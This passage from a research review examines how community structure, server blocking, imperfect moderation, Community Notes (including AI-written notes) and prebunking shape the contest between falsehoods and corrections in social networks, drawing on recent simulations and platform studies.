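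The versions can still reinforce one another if people take them as support for the same broad conclusion, such as that the vaccine is dangerous. They might even be more convincing than identical copies, because two different stories look like independent evidence. A story would then spread most widely if it combined a simple shared claim with local details mild enough not to mark it as coming from another community.

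## Can communities block falsehoods without blocking corrections?

A blocking cluster keeps out anything its members hesitate to share, whether it is true or false. If corrections need more reinforcement than falsehoods do, a falsehood can spread into a community that its correction can't enter. That would fit the Russian survey, in which people in more fragmented towns had heard more false statements but fewer true ones, though the survey cannot show why. Suppose every member has 16 friends inside the community and four outside, and all the outsiders have shared both a shocking falsehood and a dull correction. If each friend who shares the falsehood has a 5% chance of getting a member to share it too, about 18.5% of members will share it because of their outside friends. If members share the correction only after eight friends have, it never enters the community, because each member has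 only four friends outside.

### A viral falsehood against a slower correction

In *Recovering from Viral Narratives*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Galoiu (2026) simulates this kind of contest among 3,000 people in three equal communities. The falsehood is a simple contagion, with a 3% to 10% chance of passing from a sharer to a neighbour. People adopt the correction only after 15% to 30% of their neighbours have. The two messages start in different communities.

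The correction finished ahead of the falsehood by about 25% of the population in the most divided networks, but behind it by about 60% in the least divided. The two tied at a mixing share (μ) of roughly 0.35.

Divided networks favoured the correction because it started inside a community, where members could reinforce it before the falsehood arrived. It had no such start in the example above. Galoiu also assumes that nobody changes sides after adopting either message, so the correction can win only by reaching people first. The thesis therefore shows that borders between communities can protect people who hear the truth early from their own circle, but not that a correction can spread in a community that already believes the falsehood.

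Galoiu then delayed the correction by up to ten steps, a long time in simulations that generally ended within 10 to 20 steps. Delay always weakened the correction, but less so in divided networks, where the falsehood also took longer to spread.

Who started the correction mattered a great deal. In networks of 1,000 people with unequal numbers of ties, a correction that started four steps late from random people did worse as communities became more mixed. When it started from well-placed people, it finished ahead at every μ of 0.20 or more. Galoiu chose these people by their total number of ties, their ties inside the community, or how often they lay on the shortest path between others. All three methods worked about equally well, probably because they picked many of the same people, and gave the correction more than 400 extra adopters on average.

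Those starters all belonged to one community. Galoiu cites earlier research in which methods worked better when they took communities into account, but strong communities may each need their own starters. If people wait for eight of their 20 neighbours to share a correction before sharing it themselves, the earlier calculation implies that about 17.6% of an isolated community would have to share it unprompted. A disinformation operator can try to reach that share with fake accounts, but an honest campaign needs real members willing to share the correction.

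Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, model that willingness by combining complex contagion with the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. In their simulations, manipulative information dominates when the early spreaders hold it, but giving accurate information to people who are less inclined to censor themselves can reverse the outcome. The theory suggests that fake accounts could also silence the people a correction depends on by making a falsehood look popular.

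People can also check a claim for themselves. In the model in *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking* (Tambuscio, 2016), believers sometimes verify a hoax and stop believing it, and everyone sometimes forgets their conclusion. Separating gullible users from sceptical ones helps the hoax only when people forget slowly. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) gives conspiracy theories as an example of slow forgetting and rumours as an example of fast forgetting. When people forget quickly, ties between the groups can spread the hoax to the sceptics.

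The hoax dies out if believers check it often enough. The rate of checking needed depends on how credible the hoax is and how quickly people forget, but not on how fast it spreads. So in this model, an AI operator could not save a hoax just by spreading it faster. Making it more credible to its audience could work, and so might releasing a stream of new versions that nobody had checked yet.

### Servers that block one another

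Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers, and each server's administrators can block every account on another server. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) maps the follows between 5,413 servers and the blocks they issued from August 2023 to July 2024. About 932 servers issued blocks and 4,848 received them, with some doing both. The researchers divided the servers into those that issued blocks and those that didn't.

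They then simulated messages spreading between servers. Within a group, a server can pick up a message after a single exposure. For a message to cross between groups, more than a fraction T of a server's neighbours must already have it. The "attack rate" is the fraction of a group that the message eventually reaches.

When every exposure within a group succeeded, a message that started among the moderating servers reached about 96% of them, and one that started among the blocked servers reached about 80% of those. Messages from the blocked servers stopped reaching the moderating ones at a lower T than messages going the other way did. This difference favours corrections if they come mainly from moderating servers and falsehoods come mainly from blocked ones. But the advantage depends on where a message starts, so a falsehood that starts on a moderating server gets it too.

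When the researchers opened every blocked link, messages spread further overall and the moderating servers' lead in sending them grew, so the blocks are not the source of that lead. Blocking therefore reduces those servers' own reach, including the reach of any corrections they send. Much of the separation remained even without blocks, because of who follows whom.

The simulation treats each server as a single unit, although a server may host thousands of people who disagree. Servers also block one another for many reasons besides falsehoods, so the study shows how blocking affects messages in general.

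In the threshold model, a block removes bridges, which lowers μ and raises the density of the clusters on either side. A block that covers every account on a server also stops reworded versions of a story, but an operator can open accounts on a server that nobody blocks, and AI makes convincing accounts cheaper to run.

### Removing posts with an imperfect detector

Removing individual posts reduces the number of sharers people see, and it can leave corrections alone if a detector can tell them from falsehoods. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulates 240 users in six communities, some of whom post dangerous content and others useful or harmless content. A moderator punishes the users whom an error-prone detector labels dangerous. Itkin pays special attention to "bridge users", the 12% who most often lie on the shortest paths between other users.

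The population's average usefulness score barely differed between a perfect detector (2.213) and one prone to false alarms (2.216), even though the second wrongly flagged 22.8% of the bridge users. But Itkin's score for counting mistakes at bridges more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088. A platform that judged its moderation only by overall usefulness would have missed these errors.

The worse detector clearly showed up in the ordinary error rates for the whole population, so these results don't show that average accuracy hides errors at bridges. The detector's settings also imply that it would wrongly flag about 23% of all users, the same rate as among bridge users. The usefulness score did not reflect these errors, but a platform that tracked false alarms would have seen them.

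In Itkin's basic model, where users influence only their immediate neighbours, mistakenly giving dangerous content to bridge users made the population no more radical than giving it to others. Itkin then let the content spread from person to person and added many more ties between communities. When users adopted it only after 35% of the people who influenced them had, it peaked at about 56% of the population if it started with bridge users and 37% if it started with random other users. It also peaked at about 56% when it started with well-connected users who were not bridges, so bridge users spread it further because they tended to have many ties.

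Itkin therefore suggests auditing errors by how many ties users have, which is easy to measure. False alarms about well-connected users could especially hinder corrections, since these users were the best starters in Galoiu's simulations.

A more accurate detector cut Itkin's score by more than half, but harsher punishment of suspected bridge users made little difference. Cheap, varied content threatens that accuracy. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found in *The Synthetic Media Shift* that tools for detecting AI-made images became steadily less reliable as image generators improved.

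### Notes that need agreement across viewpoints

X shows a Community Note under a misleading post only if volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Once attached, the note crosses every bridge that the post crosses, so it doesn't have to spread through its own cascade. The note makes sharing that post less rewarding, so in the threshold model it raises q for the falsehood without affecting anything else.

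The scoring algorithm explains each rating by four things: the average rating on the site, the rater's general generosity, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and the note's own helpfulness. Praise from one side counts mostly as a match of viewpoints. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, among other conditions. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that for a note with k ratings, this score is roughly

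r × k / (k + 9)

where r is the average rating left over after subtracting the first three things. A note with ten ratings therefore needs an r of 0.76, while one with 50 needs only 0.47. The rule makes it harder for a few allies to push a bad note through, but it also holds up good notes that few people have rated.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured how notes affect the spread of posts. They followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a note, and compared each post that had a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that had none. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison predicted. Together, these figures suggest that people who saw a post with a note were about 38% less likely to repost it.

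A drop of that size could stop some cascades. In the model by Wan and colleagues, when people have ten ties and one step to influence others, a simple contagion takes off if each exposure has more than about an 11% chance of leading to a share. A 38% cut would lower a story's chance from 15% to about 9%, below that threshold.

Most notes arrive too late to prevent much of a post's spread. Notes reduced reposts by only 11.6% over the posts' whole lives, and Slaughter and colleagues' estimates imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the average note appeared. Posts with notes also had shorter chains of reposts than comparable posts that grew by the same amount. Shorter chains might keep a falsehood from reaching distant communities, but the researchers did not track communities.

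The effect of notes on the whole platform is less clear. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes may work well on the posts that display them but make little difference overall, because most misleading posts never display one.

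Laprevotte reports that X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, an average of 26 hours after the post. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on it. Users find corrections much sooner than they agree on them. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that fact-checking replies appeared before the first note on more than 99% of the misleading posts it examined.

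Waiting for agreement may make corrections less likely to drive people back into echo chambers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites evidence that fact-checks from individuals can have this effect and that community notes seem to avoid it. People who retreat after one correction may be harder to reach with the next.

### AI-made posts and AI-written notes

Chrysidis and colleagues used more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts to compare AI-made pictures and videos with edited ones and with real ones with false captions. The table shows their results for videos. In the last column, a figure above 1 means a type was more common among the most popular 1% of posts than among all posts studied.

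| Type of video | Median hours to first note | Posts on which raters agreed about a note | Presence among viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption | 9.1 | 29.5% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 9.8 | 29.9% | 1.13 |
| AI-made | 11.3 | 36.2% | 1.25 |

AI-made videos therefore had longer to spread before anyone proposed a note, but raters then agreed more often. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in the videos made them easier to judge. If so, the advantage may disappear as video generators improve. The data also leave out AI-made posts that nobody noticed were misleading.

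Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes too, although people still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by members of the team that runs the programme, reports that the number of notes shown each day grew by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, the team's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

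*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a separate AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The study compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre all found the AI's notes helpful more often than the human notes, though the gap was smallest on the right. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI had little or no advantage.

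AI can produce corrections almost as easily as falsehoods, but people still have to rate each correction, so varying a falsehood weakens Community Notes mainly by using up raters' time. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer. If an operator posts 1,000 versions of a falsehood that each need a separate note, publishing all the notes would take at least 10,000 ratings.

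Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind several notes that X has already published. On data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. Notes that X published anyway would typically have appeared only 0.9 hours earlier.

An operator could also attack the ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes, and other research in which accounts manipulated the algorithm by faking agreement across party lines. Patient AI-run accounts seem well suited to both tactics. Requiring agreement across viewpoints works well for telling corrections from falsehoods only if real people hold those viewpoints. Even then, raters may reject any correction to a falsehood that their side badly wants to believe.

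### Warning people in advance

Prebunking aims to raise people's threshold, q, by warning them about a falsehood, or teaching them the tricks behind it, before they see it. If q rises from 0.4 to 0.5, somebody with 20 neighbours needs ten of them to share a story instead of eight. The seeds needed to fill an isolated community rise from 17.6% of its members to about 27%, by the mean-field equation used earlier. A cluster can then block the story with a density just above 0.5 instead of 0.6.

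But if prebunking makes people suspicious of everything, it also makes them less likely to believe corrections. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports in its title that this can be avoided. However, *Beyond Belief* (2026), which studied language models rather than people, found that most of the interventions it tested made the models more sceptical in general without making them much better at telling true claims from false ones.

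How well prebunking works against varied content depends on what it teaches. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes warnings about a particular false claim from lessons about techniques such as cherry-picking. An operator can get around a warning by inventing a new claim, but a lesson should still work on many rewordings that use the same technique. The paper expresses doubt, however, that one lesson works equally well in every community. The protection also fades as people forget the lesson, according to research cited in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026).

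There is some reason to start with the most susceptible people. IESE Business School's *Misinformation in social networks* (2026) describes a mathematical model by the economist Manuel Mueller-Frank in which one unsophisticated person, exposed to enough misinformation, eventually sways an entire network. Exposing only the more sophisticated members has a negligible effect on the rest. In the eight-person network, one gullible member was not always enough to spread a story, because the others had fixed thresholds. People in Mueller-Frank's model keep adjusting their opinions to one another's, so a single gullible person does more damage.

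### Closed and vetted groups

A private group can cut its ties to outsiders, check who joins, or both. Cutting ties lowers μ, which keeps out corrections as well as falsehoods. If a real member then brings in a falsehood, the correction has to start inside the group too. Community Notes may not help, because a screenshot taken before a note appeared doesn't include the note.

The Mastodon simulations are the closest evidence on whether blocking falsehoods also blocks corrections. Blocks between servers kept more messages inside the group where they started, regardless of content. Tambuscio's model suggests that closing a group is most dangerous when its members are gullible and people remember the falsehood for a long time. A closed group is safer if it includes somebody who checks claims and is willing to contradict a friend.

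Checking who joins is more selective, because it keeps out fake accounts without cutting members off from outside sources. A neighbourhood group could insist on meeting each new member in person and still allow links to any newspaper. Rewording a falsehood doesn't help an account pass that check. Online-only checks are weaker, since an AI persona may hold a convincing conversation for weeks.
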